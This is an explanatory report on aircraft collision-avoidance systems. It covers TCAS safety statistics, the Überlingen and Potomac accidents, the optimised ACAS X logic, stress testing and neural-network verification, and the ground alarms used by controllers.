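Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, so engineers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than one in ten of these is an actual collision. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 100% means that TCAS makes no difference, and a higher ratio means that it makes near mid-air collisions more likely.

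Measuring it requires an encounter model. The US model of 2008 used nine months of radar data, covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. To generate a new encounter, a program draws starting positions and speeds at random, in the proportions found in the data, then repeatedly draws small changes in speed, turn and climb. The model also preserves relationships between these quantities, such as that aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. A simulator then runs the encounter twice from the same start, once without TCAS and once with it. Kuchar and Drumm's simulator contained the same certified code used on airliners, and could run a million encounters in about three and a half hours.

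Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) simulated 500,000 encounters in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*. Even without TCAS, only about three encounters in 1,000 end in a near mid-air collision, so 500,000 ordinary encounters would produce about 1,500. With TCAS there might be 24, too few for a precise estimate. They therefore made dangerous encounters more common in the sample and gave each one less weight in the total. This method works for a risk ratio of a few per cent, but no practical amount of testing can establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

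Katz and colleagues convert the results into the figures people usually quote, in which TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it and about 62 if both have it and both pilots obey it. The risk ratios for version 7.0 are below, with those from a European encounter model for comparison.

| Situation | US model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft has TCAS and its pilot obeys | 12.46% (8 times safer) | 23.1% (4 times safer) |
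| Both have TCAS and both pilots obey | 1.61% (62 times safer) | 2.0% (50 times safer) |
| Both have TCAS, but one pilot ignores it | 9.85% (10 times safer) | 23.1% (4 times safer) |

The same software does only half as well in the European model when it protects one aircraft alone. Espindle and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the other aircraft, which fly level less often in Europe. Between 60 and 75% of aircraft in US encounters fly level, compared with 35 to 55% in European ones, and a straight-line projection is less reliable for an aircraft that is starting or ending a climb. A TCAS risk ratio calculated for one airspace therefore can't simply be applied to another.

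TCAS also causes some near mid-air collisions. For every 1,000 that would occur without it, 16 occur with it if both pilots follow its instructions, and the instructions cause 3 of those 16. If one pilot ignores the instructions, 98 occur, 45 of them caused by the instructions.

In these simulations, a pilot who obeys waits five seconds and then makes exactly the manoeuvre assumed in the software. Kuchar and Drumm compared this with radar recordings of aircraft around Boston in 2005 and 2006. After an instruction to climb, only 13% of pilots responded that quickly and strongly. Another 63% moved the right way but more slowly or gently, and 24% went the wrong way. Some of these pilots probably had the other aircraft in sight and judged the instruction unnecessary, so the figures may exaggerate the danger. Even so, they suggest that the 62-fold reduction in risk is an upper limit. If each pilot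 independently had a 24% chance of ignoring TCAS and otherwise responded perfectly, the risk ratio in the US model would be about 10%, which is a 10-fold reduction rather than a 62-fold one.

### Four aircraft

These figures came two decades after TCAS was ready for service. The FAA's safety studies in the 1980s used older encounter models. They estimated that fewer than a tenth of near mid-air collisions would remain with TCAS, but predicted that it would also cause some. Simulation could not establish how often the alarm would go off on ordinary flights or how crews would react.

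Airlines tested the collision alarm in stages. In the winter of 1981–82, Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights with its display hidden from the pilots. In 1987 it flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours, and pilots could follow the instructions in clear weather. United and Northwest then each flew two airliners with equipment close to the planned production model, for about 4,500 hours in all, under the Limited Installation Program (also called the Limited Implementation Program).

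The trials were too short to show much about collisions. At the rate in the 2008 US model, an aircraft without TCAS would have a near mid-air collision about once in 20,000 flight hours, so 6,600 hours of trials would probably not have included one even with TCAS switched off. The trials did show that TCAS gave too many alerts, especially at low altitude. Katz and colleagues report that the programme led engineers to raise the height below which TCAS suppresses alerts. The pilots liked TCAS, and United reported that they "felt naked" when the trial ended.

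RTCA, the body that publishes the airborne software standard, wrote the performance standard for TCAS, including its logic. The FAA turned this into an order for manufacturers in October 1988, and the installation then needed separate approval for each airliner model. By this time the logic was already changing. In the version that United flew, if the other aircraft changed course after an instruction, TCAS could report itself as "invalid" and leave the crew to manage alone. The next revision corrected this, but United pointed out that no airline would have flown the revision before it was certified.

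Congress had required every large airliner to carry the collision alarm by December 1991, and in 1988 it asked its Office of Technology Assessment whether this deadline was safe. The office's report, *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), found no fundamental flaw in the system. But no more than two equipped airliners had ever flown at the same time, so nobody knew how pilots, controllers and hundreds of alarms would affect one another. The office recommended equipping 15 to 30% of the fleet, or 600 to 1,200 aircraft, by the end of 1990 and studying the results closely while manufacturers could still change the remaining units. Its workshop participants suggested reaching 50 to 60% by the end of 1991 and the whole fleet a year or two later. Without a phased rollout, the office warned, airlines might equip every aircraft and then learn that all the units needed major changes.

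This was good advice, because testing more aircraft one at a time would have improved the estimate of the alert rate but would not have shown how TCAS affected a busy airport when most of its traffic had it. Congress moved the final deadline to the end of 1993, and the FAA began a large evaluation in late 1991.

The software also needed a specification that people could check. The original was in pseudocode, which is partway between English and a programming language. In the early 1990s Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, rewrote it as a formal specification, which the FAA adopted. The group described TCAS as a set of states, such as "no threat" and "threat", and used tables of true and false conditions to define when it moved from one to another. Engineers and pilots could read the tables without learning to program. Software could also search the tables for situations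 in which two contradictory rules apply or no rule applies. A specification can pass both checks and still contain a wrong assumption, for instance about what pilots will do.

### Two rounds of corrections

Wider use soon exposed faults that had not been found in the trials. Version 6.04a, published in May 1993, reduced nuisance alerts at low altitude and when aircraft were levelling off. The level-off alerts occurred because the system projected each aircraft's path in a straight line, without accounting for a planned level-off, so a climbing aircraft appeared set to pass through the altitude of one above it.

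The same version corrected a more serious fault in the rules for altitude crossings, which are instructions to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude. A crossing is risky because the other aircraft may not follow its projected path. If a climbing aircraft levels off, a pilot who has descended to pass beneath it may be heading straight for it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes the fault in versions 6.02 and 6.04 as a "potential safety problem", and the FAA required the correction by December 1994.

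The large evaluation then showed that pilots in service often moved much further to resolve an advisory than analysts had forecast, which disrupted controllers' work. The analysts had calculated from radar data that a pilot would need to move less than 300 feet in 90% of cases. Version 7.0 was meant to reduce the number of advisories and the size of the manoeuvres. For example, it stopped the alarm when the aircraft would pass far enough apart horizontally. It contained at least 300 changes, and testers ran about two million simulated encounters to check them. RTCA approved the standard in December 1997, and US airlines began installing Version 7.0 voluntarily in late 1999.

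That much testing was necessary because the rules affect one another. Katz and colleagues explain that changing any rule or threshold can alter the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. This difficulty was one reason for developing ACAS X, whose logic is computed by an optimiser.

Version 7.0 also allowed TCAS to reverse an instruction when both aircraft had the system. A reversal would be useful if, say, one pilot failed to climb as instructed and the other was descending towards the same height. In early 2000, a few months after the first US installations, European researchers found in simulations that reversals sometimes came too late or not at all.

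### Überlingen

On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided over Japan. A controller had told the 747's crew to descend, and they kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The DC-10's crew were also descending, following an instruction from their own TCAS. TCAS did not reverse either instruction. The pilots avoided each other by sight, but the violent manoeuvre injured people on board.

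The same thing happened seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, over southern Germany. A Russian Tupolev 154 carrying schoolchildren to Spain and a Boeing 757 freighter operated by DHL were both cruising at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late. He was working alone and dealing with another aircraft at a second screen, while technicians carried out maintenance on his equipment.

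Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the freighter to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the freighter's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. TCAS responded with instructions for the Tupolev to climb faster and the freighter to descend faster. About 35 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, the aircraft collided over the town of Überlingen at 34,940 feet. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

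A reversal would probably have saved them. The Tupolev's crew were already descending and would have received an instruction to descend, while the freighter's crew had obeyed TCAS so far and would probably have climbed. According to Kuchar and Drumm, version 7.0 could reverse an instruction only if four conditions held:

1. The aircraft starting the reversal had the lower address, and so had priority.
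2. The projection showed too little separation under the current instruction.
3. The projection showed enough separation under the opposite instruction.
4. The aircraft were at least 100 feet apart vertically.

The Tupolev had the lower address, so the reversal depended on its computer. That computer projected the flight path as if the crew were climbing as instructed. A climbing Tupolev would have cleared the freighter easily, so the second condition was not met until the last few seconds. TCAS was measuring the Tupolev's altitude every second and could have detected the descent, but the rule did not use this information.

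Giving priority to the freighter would probably not have helped. Its crew were obeying the alarm, so its projection correctly showed a collision, and the first three conditions for a reversal would have been met. The fourth would have failed because the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height throughout the encounter. The designers had added this condition to prevent reversals as two aircraft crossed in altitude, but it also prevented them when both aircraft were descending side by side, when a reversal was most needed.

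The German investigators named the Tupolev crew's decision to follow the controller instead of TCAS as an immediate cause of the accident. That is a fair description, but pilots normally have to obey controllers, and the rules were less clear then than they are now about which took priority. Current procedures give TCAS priority and require controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its crew report that they are responding to a TCAS instruction.

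### Nearly six years to version 7.1

After the accident, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, searched for similar cases and identified ten, including Überlingen, in which one pilot flew against a TCAS instruction, the system issued no reversal, and the aircraft collided or nearly did. It estimated from the number of flight hours searched that this happened more than 50 times a year in Europe and might cause a collision there every four years. Lincoln Laboratory found two cases of late reversal around Boston. In one, in April 2005, an airliner obeyed an instruction to descend while an aircraft without TCAS, probably trying to avoid it by sight, descended too. TCAS reversed the instruction just as they passed, about 100 feet apart vertically and less than a third of a mile horizontally.

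European researchers proposed that TCAS check whether the aircraft was moving as instructed and, if it wasn't, base its projection on the aircraft's actual vertical speed. They also proposed dropping the 100-foot condition in vertical chases like the one at Überlingen. With both changes, TCAS would have reversed its instructions there, whichever aircraft had priority.

Reversing an instruction could also cause new accidents. Only a few seconds may remain by the time a reversal looks necessary, and if the pilots have just begun to obey the first instruction, reversing it can bring the aircraft together. The FAA and Eurocontrol studied the proposal from 2004 to 2006. In simulated encounters between two TCAS aircraft in which one aircraft's pilot did not follow the instructions, the change increased the vertical separation in 92% of the cases it affected. It prevented near mid-air collisions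 in 22% of those cases and caused them in 2%.

RTCA approved version 7.1 in June 2008, nearly six years after the collision and more than eight after researchers had found the fault. The standard also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which version 7.0 would have announced in the worked example above. Pilots had to read the required speed from a dial, and monitoring showed that some adjusted their speed the wrong way. The new instruction, "level off, level off", is easier to understand and in the example gives 690 feet of separation instead of 510.

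These improvements barely changed the overall risk ratio. In the US model, it fell from 1.61 to 1.59% when both pilots obeyed TCAS, and from 9.85 to 9.61% when one did not. Vertical chases make up a small share of all encounters, so even a large improvement in them has little effect on the average. Espindle and colleagues used a more informative comparison for encounters in which one pilot ignores TCAS. Upgrading from version 7.0 to 7.1 would prevent about 187 near mid-air collisions per billion flight hours and cause about 6 that version 7.0 would have prevented.

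Some of the delay was justified, since a hasty correction to the reversal rules could also have killed people. But the comparison favoured the upgrade by about 30 to 1, and waiting was risky too. At Eurocontrol's estimated rate of one collision every four years, Europe had only about a 22% chance of going six years without another. It did go six years without one, perhaps because pilots were better trained after 2002, because the estimate was too high, or by luck. After the standard was approved, the correction still had to reach the aircraft. The FAA expected the first version 7.1 units to enter service in 2010 or 2011, and older versions to keep flying "for the foreseeable future" where regulations allowed.

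### Below 900 feet

By the start of 2025, jet airliners had gone nine years without a mid-air collision anywhere in the world. Katz and colleagues estimate the current collision rate at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. TCAS contributed to the decline, but the rate had begun to fall well before 1990, as radar and air traffic control improved.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, blamed failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management.

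About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet, but they did not hear the word "circling", which would have told them that the jet was turning towards another runway. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the crew were wearing night vision goggles, believed they had the jet in sight and were flying above their route's maximum height. Another blocked transmission kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alarm.

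The jet had TCAS, which NTSB (2026) said "worked as designed". Its crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory, because TCAS does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing.

There are good reasons for this limit. Aircraft near an airport often pass safely at close range, and a false alarm can disrupt a landing. An instruction to descend could also send an airliner into the ground. The Limited Installation Program had pushed designers towards having TCAS issue fewer alerts near the ground, where nuisance alerts were most common. At Überlingen, engineers could identify a rule that failed to serve its purpose. The rule in Washington worked as its designers intended, and the dispute is about whether they struck the right balance between avoiding needless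 alarms near the ground and preventing collisions there.

The board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, asks the FAA to reopen that question. Several of its recommendations concern collision alarms:

- The FAA should study whether ACAS Xa, the airliner version of TCAS's successor, could safely issue advisories at lower heights. If it can, the FAA should require the change on all aircraft that must carry TCAS.
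- New and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS should have the appropriate version of ACAS X instead.
- Helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports should carry ACAS Xr, the version for rotorcraft, once its standard exists.
- Traffic advisories should announce where the other aircraft is, how far away, how high, and whether it is climbing or descending. At present the crew hear only "traffic, traffic" and have to find the rest on a display.

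The third recommendation addresses a problem that no correction to the jet's own software could fix. When only one aircraft has TCAS, the other crew receive no instruction. Even at heights where advisories work, the simulated risk ratio is then about 12%, compared with under 2% when both aircraft have TCAS. According to AVweb, investigators concluded that ACAS Xa and Xr could have significantly reduced the risk of this collision.

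The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. In July 2026, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said in a statement on the open recommendations that the FAA, the Army and the other recipients had to carry out all 50 to prevent another such accident.

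## How did an optimised table replace hand-written rules?

ACAS Xa gives pilots the same kinds of instruction as TCAS, which the NTSB wants it to replace on airliners, but chooses them by comparing numbers in a table. A computer calculated the numbers from a list of penalties and a statistical model of how aircraft and pilots behave. RTCA accepted the system as a standard in September 2018, although nobody can read the table as a set of rules.

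The FAA began formal research on a successor to TCAS in 2009 because TCAS was hard to change and issued alerts too often. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that more than 80% of the alerts recorded around busy US airports came during normal operations, and that about half came from aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically.

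### Four ingredients

The engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory described the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to write down a series of decisions whose results are partly random. It has four parts:

- The states are the situations the aircraft can be in. For the airliner version, a state combines the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the two are close horizontally, and the instruction already in force.
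- The actions are the possible instructions, including none.
- The transitions are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and the action. The other aircraft may speed up or slow down vertically at random, and the pilot's reaction time varies, whereas TCAS assumes a delay of exactly five seconds.
- The penalties are large for a collision and much smaller for issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction.

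"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the aircraft got there. The state therefore has to include the instruction already in force, because otherwise the computer couldn't distinguish a reversal from a first instruction.

### Working backwards from the collision

A simplified example shows how the computer fills in the table. Suppose height is divided into levels and time into steps, and two aircraft collide if they are on the same level when no steps are left. Without an instruction, the pilot's aircraft stays on its level 60% of the time, drifts up one level 20% of the time and drifts down one level 20% of the time. After "climb", it rises one level 80% of the time and otherwise stays where it is because the pilot reacted late. "Descend" works the same way in the opposite direction. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and each step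 under an instruction carries a penalty of 10.

The method, dynamic programming, starts with the last step. If both aircraft are on the same level, the average penalty is 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 for silence and 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210 for "climb". The computer records the lower figure, 210, as the penalty for that state. If the pilot's aircraft is one level higher, the penalty is 200 for silence and 10 for "climb", so the computer records 10.

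With two steps left, the computer uses those recorded costs instead of following each path to its end. For two aircraft on the same level, the cost of silence is 0.6 × 210 + 0.4 × 10 = 130, and the cost of "climb" is 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 210 = 60.

| Steps left | Pilot's aircraft | Silence | Climb | Descend | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same level | 600 | 210 | 210 | Climb or descend |
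| 1 | One level above | 200 | 10 | 810 | Climb |
| 1 | Two levels above | 0 | 10 | 10 | Silence |
| 2 | Same level | 130 | 60 | 60 | Climb or descend |
| 2 | One level above | 48 | 12 | 180 | Climb |
| 2 | Two levels above | 2 | 10 | 18 | Silence |

The last row shows the benefit of working backwards. If nobody acts, an aircraft two levels clear has a 4% chance of sinking twice and colliding, which gives an average penalty of 40. If the alarm could only sound now, the best choice would therefore be to issue "climb" immediately, for a penalty of 10. But waiting has an average penalty of only 2, because the alarm can still issue "climb" one step later if the aircraft sinks.

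*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that the real calculation involves as many as 10 million states. There are more possible paths through these states than particles in the universe, but a desktop computer completed the calculation in about ten minutes by working backwards. The resulting table filled about 300 megabytes.

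### Reading the table with imperfect instruments

The calculation assumes that the exact positions of both aircraft are known. In flight, ACAS X has only noisy measurements, so it keeps a set of possible states, each weighted by how likely it is. Once a second, it looks up the penalty for every action in each state, uses the weights to average each action's penalties, and picks the action with the lowest average.

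Suppose that two steps remain in the example, and that the pilot's aircraft is equally likely to be one level above the other or one level below. "Climb" carries a penalty of 12 if the aircraft is above and 180 if it is below, an average of 96. "Descend" also averages 96, and silence averages 48, so the system gives no alert yet. If the aircraft is instead either one or two levels above, "climb" has the lowest average penalty once the chance of being only one level above exceeds about 18%.

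The optimised logic has a similar delay, which TCAS lacks. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, waiting to see which ends up higher can be better than giving an instruction that may need reversing.

The averaging is a shortcut that treats the uncertainty as if it will disappear after the next step, because the costs in the table were calculated for exactly known positions. The system also adds some costs as it reads the table. One discourages instructions to descend near the ground, and another almost entirely prevents instructions that conflict with a message from the other aircraft.

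### Fifteen months of tuning

An optimiser finds the behaviour with the lowest total penalty, so people had to find penalties that led to behaviour pilots would accept. Holland and colleagues describe how the team produced nine versions of the table in fifteen months. The team ran each version through millions of encounters from the US encounter model and more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around busy airports, compared it with TCAS, and then adjusted the penalties.

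The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The final version had about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

The first three versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind, which tell a pilot to climb or descend. In response, the team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the instruction and what the aircraft was already doing. As a side effect, ACAS X now started with gentler instructions and had to strengthen them 6% more often than TCAS did.

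The penalties had in effect become the specification, and the team could find a bad penalty only by observing the behaviour it produced. The model of aircraft movement could also be wrong. In simulated approaches to parallel runways, an earlier version of the system gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of over a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model used in the optimisation did not include such approaches. TCAS's encounter models were used only for testing, but a mistake in this model could change the instructions pilots received. To address this, the team created a separate table, ACAS Xo, for use against an aircraft that the crew has selected.

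Tuning against averages can also miss rare failures, because they barely affect the average. Experts examined hundreds of encounters one by one, but these were a tiny fraction of the total.

### Searching for failures

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched directly for rare failures, using a method called *Adaptive Stress Testing*. A simulator flies two aircraft with prototype alarms, while a search program controls the chance events, such as when a pilot turns or climbs. The program receives a large reward if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, and otherwise loses points according to how far apart the aircraft passed. At every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen events is added to its score, so it loses more points for unlikely events. Without this penalty, the search could settle on unrealistic failures, since almost any alarm can be beaten by a pilot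 who suddenly dives at another aircraft. Over thousands of attempts, the program learns to find failures that are as likely as possible.

The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions. The positions were chosen to be dangerous and the program was designed to cause failures, so this is not a failure rate. In several cases the two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the aircraft told to climb was already below the other one when it began to do so.

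With three aircraft, the search succeeded from 25 of 100 positions and found a fault in how the alarms coordinate. The alarms exchange "do not climb" and "do not descend" messages in pairs. An aircraft that receives both normally stays level while the others move around it. In rare cases, all three aircraft received both messages and stayed level. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it for both TCAS and ACAS X.

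Lee and colleagues then ran the two systems side by side, looking for encounters in which only one failed. Of 2,700 starting positions, 10 led to failures of ACAS X alone and 22 to failures of TCAS alone. ACAS X tends to wait before alerting, which prevents many needless alerts but sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending very fast.

These searches assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so they could not find failures caused by a bad measurement or a pilot who disobeyed. A search can also miss failures that exist. Formal methods can prove that a failure is impossible, either by checking every state of a mathematical model or by deriving the result from equations of motion. Researchers have applied them to collision alarms, but Lee and colleagues note that such analyses often simplify the model or cover only part of the system,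 because the whole system is too large to analyse. A proof about a simplified model may not hold for the real alarm.

### In the air

The developers also made two series of test flights with ACAS Xa, with 279 scripted encounters in all. According to Katz and colleagues, the flights exposed several performance problems, let pilots comment on the alerts and helped correct the simulators. The flights could not measure how safe the system was, because the crews had to stay a safe distance apart and because even 279 encounters without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 93.

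In the operational evaluation that followed, ACAS Xa flew around the United States for nine months in unscripted traffic. The evaluation mainly tested whether the alerts were acceptable in ordinary use. It led to changes in the rules for traffic advisories and in the software that tracks other aircraft. Like the airline trials of TCAS, it was too short to show much about near mid-air collisions.

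### How much safer than TCAS?

The safety figures therefore come from simulation. Lee and colleagues reproduce results that the FAA presented to RTCA in 2018 for a late prototype. The first three rows give near mid-air collisions per million encounters for three simulated sets, and the other rows give total counts from 293,101 recorded encounters.

| Measure | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
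| Near mid-air collisions, US encounter model | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| Near mid-air collisions, second set | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| Near mid-air collisions, a much more dangerous set | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |
| Aircraft receiving an alert | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Encounters in which the aircraft crossed in height | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversed instructions | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The safety gain on the US encounter model is much smaller than the 59% that Holland and colleagues had reported on the same model five years earlier. The two sets of tests may have used different assumptions about pilots and equipment, or later changes to the table may have reduced safety somewhat in exchange for fewer alerts. The published figures are not enough to show which explanation is right, but the later ones are for a system much closer to the one RTCA approved.

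The alert figures may overstate the advantage of ACAS X, because the recorded encounters came from a programme that monitors TCAS alerts and so probably left out those in which only ACAS X would have issued an alert. Eurocontrol's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) reduces this problem by including recorded encounters in which either system would have issued an instruction. It still found about 60% fewer instructions with ACAS Xa, so the reduction appears to be real.

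The European study also simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, using a model fitted to 12 million hours of European radar data. When pilots obeyed instructions, ACAS Xa was 16 to 24% safer than TCAS 7.1, depending on whether the other aircraft was broadcasting its satellite position. When one pilot disobeyed, as at Überlingen, it was about 47% safer.

TCAS did better in a few situations. It was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had an alarm and both pilots obeyed. It also issued an instruction in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. The encounters without an instruction involved aircraft converging very slowly, and Eurocontrol found no harm to safety in the simulations. Eurocontrol recommended accepting ACAS Xa in Europe, monitoring it in service and teaching pilots that some very close encounters will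 not trigger an instruction.

### Approving a table

Regulators could use the existing collision alarm, TCAS, as a safety benchmark for the new one, ACAS X. Holland and colleagues explain that the team required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure, although the final tuned version fell short on strengthened instructions. ACAS X also uses the same instructions and coordination messages as TCAS, so it can work alongside older units and pilots don't need to learn new responses.

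RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, developed the standard together. Their committees included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions of pilots and controllers. The designers regularly reported results to the committees, and others in the industry did their own evaluations. Engineers also plotted slices of the table as coloured maps, with height on one axis and time on the other, so that experts could see and debate where a "climb" alarm would sound.

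The table makes verification, one part of approval, simpler than it was for TCAS. Each TCAS manufacturer had to turn a complicated set of written rules into working code. The ACAS X standard supplies the table and the program for reading it, so a manufacturer mainly has to show that its unit produces the same results. An update can replace the table without changing the code. Validation relies on the simulations and flights. Once the standard was finished, approval followed the same steps as for TCAS.

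People still designed much of ACAS X. They chose the penalties, what to include in a state, how finely to divide it, the model of pilots' reactions and the extra penalties added in flight. They also decided how many needless alerts were worth accepting to prevent a collision. The optimiser then calculated what followed from these choices, a step that the designers of TCAS had to do by hand.

### A network in place of the table

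The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can also tell an aircraft to turn. Its horizontal table has to cover the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are close in height. If each of these six quantities took 40 values, there would be about 4 billion combinations, and the table would need a score for every instruction in each one.

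*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that the full results fill hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned out the horizontal table about 180-fold, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, while one current flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. The paper describes the table's size as an obstacle to ACAS X in general, but its figures are for the unmanned version, and ACAS Xa has already flown for months.

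Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. Unlike a network that finds runways in photographs, these networks don't have to cope with unfamiliar examples, because the table supplies the correct answer for every entry. Researchers can train and test them on the same data, but still need to know what the networks do between entries, where a small change in position might lead to the wrong instruction.

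These networks were among the first subjects of neural network verification, the attempt to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a range. Suppose the other aircraft is between 100 and 500 feet below, and let *x* be that distance in hundreds of feet. A tiny network has two units. The first outputs *x* − 2 and the second outputs 4 − *x*, but each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network outputs "climb" if the first unit's output plus twice the second's, minus 1, is above zero.

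Each unit is either on or off, and the total follows a straight line between the points where a unit switches, *x* = 2 and *x* = 4. Each straight segment is lowest at one of its ends, so it is enough to check *x* = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The totals there are 5, 3, 1 and 2, all above zero, which proves that the network outputs "climb" at every distance in the range. Ordinary tests at four distances would have shown this only for those distances.

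With hundreds of units there are far too many on-off combinations to check this way. A program called Reluplex was the first solver of its kind designed for deep networks, and it proved ten properties about avoiding other aircraft for early ACAS Xu networks. One typical property, described by Katz and colleagues, is that the network must always advise moving up when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. Christensen and colleagues warn that Reluplex's computing time grows exponentially with network size. Later researchers proved that compression had preserved the pattern of instructions in the table. Others included the aircraft's motion and proved that simplified networks kept aircraft apart over a whole encounter. None of these proofs showed that a network agreed with the table everywhere.

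### Storing the mistakes

The DLR team's solution is to keep a list of the network's mistakes. They run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct instruction wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the computer checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. The combination gives the correct instruction for every entry even if the network is poor, though a poor network needs a longer list. Christensen and colleagues call the combination a Safety Net and tested it on two simplified public versions of ACAS X.

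| | Turning version | Climbing version |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mistakes to store | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 5 megabytes | 234 megabytes |

Both would fit in current flight computers, and the team argues that checking every entry meets several of EASA's draft requirements for trained systems. But the guarantee holds only at the table's entries. Between entries, the computer uses the nearest one, whereas the original ACAS X blends the values of neighbouring entries. An earlier Safety Net study proved agreement across whole regions between entries, but only for fixed speeds and a single moment in the encounter.

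The saving in memory is also less impressive than it looks, because the team compares its results with a 4-gigabyte table for a much larger problem. In the team's turning version, for example, both aircraft always fly at about 118 knots. Since a Safety Net gives only the best instruction for the nearest entry, a plain list of those instructions would do the same job. At one byte each, the list would take about 2 megabytes for turning and 36 for climbing, less than the Safety Nets take. The team estimates that storing the mistakes more efficiently would cut the climbing version to about 21 megabytes. That would be a real saving over the list, but a full-sized version has yet to be built.

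A second DLR paper deals with EASA's demand that test data represent the conditions in which a system will operate. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examined 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations of each simplified alarm. They divided the range of height differences into 100 bands and found data in about 90% of them. However, most of the data came from height differences of 500 feet or less, while their target distribution extended to about 2,800 feet.

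These data scored "fail" on one statistical measure of the mismatch and "good" on another. The team had no suitable flight data, so it used expert judgement to set the target. EASA sets no numerical limit for either measure, so whether the data pass depends on which measure a developer chooses and what the experts believe about ordinary traffic.

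## How have controllers' warning systems fared in daily use?

Air traffic controllers have their own alarms, which run on ground computers and use radar data. Controllers have used them since the 1970s, longer than pilots have had TCAS. Each facility adjusts the alarms to its own airspace because they would otherwise go off constantly. On Guam, these adjustments had left one alarm almost completely off by the time a Korean Air jumbo jet flew into a hill there in 1997.

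### Two straight lines

The minimum safe altitude warning alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low. The FAA introduced it after an Eastern Air Lines jet descended and crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1972 while its crew were busy with a faulty indicator light. The system's computer divides the area around the radar into squares, typically two nautical miles on a side, and stores the height of the tallest hill or mast in each. It then compares those heights with the altitude each aircraft's transponder reports.

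Suppose an aircraft at 3,000 feet is descending at 1,500 feet a minute, and the square ahead contains a 2,000-foot hill. With a safety margin of 500 feet, the lowest acceptable altitude there is 2,500 feet. The aircraft is still above that, but the computer also extends its path in a straight line. In 30 seconds it will be at 2,250 feet, so the alarm sounds now. (These settings are for illustration.)

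This rule can't work near a runway, because every landing aircraft has to come within 500 feet of the ground. Engineers therefore define a corridor along each approach where the computer checks the aircraft against the published descent path instead. They also mark areas where the alarm stays silent. They have to draw these corridors and areas for each airport, and redraw them when an approach changes.

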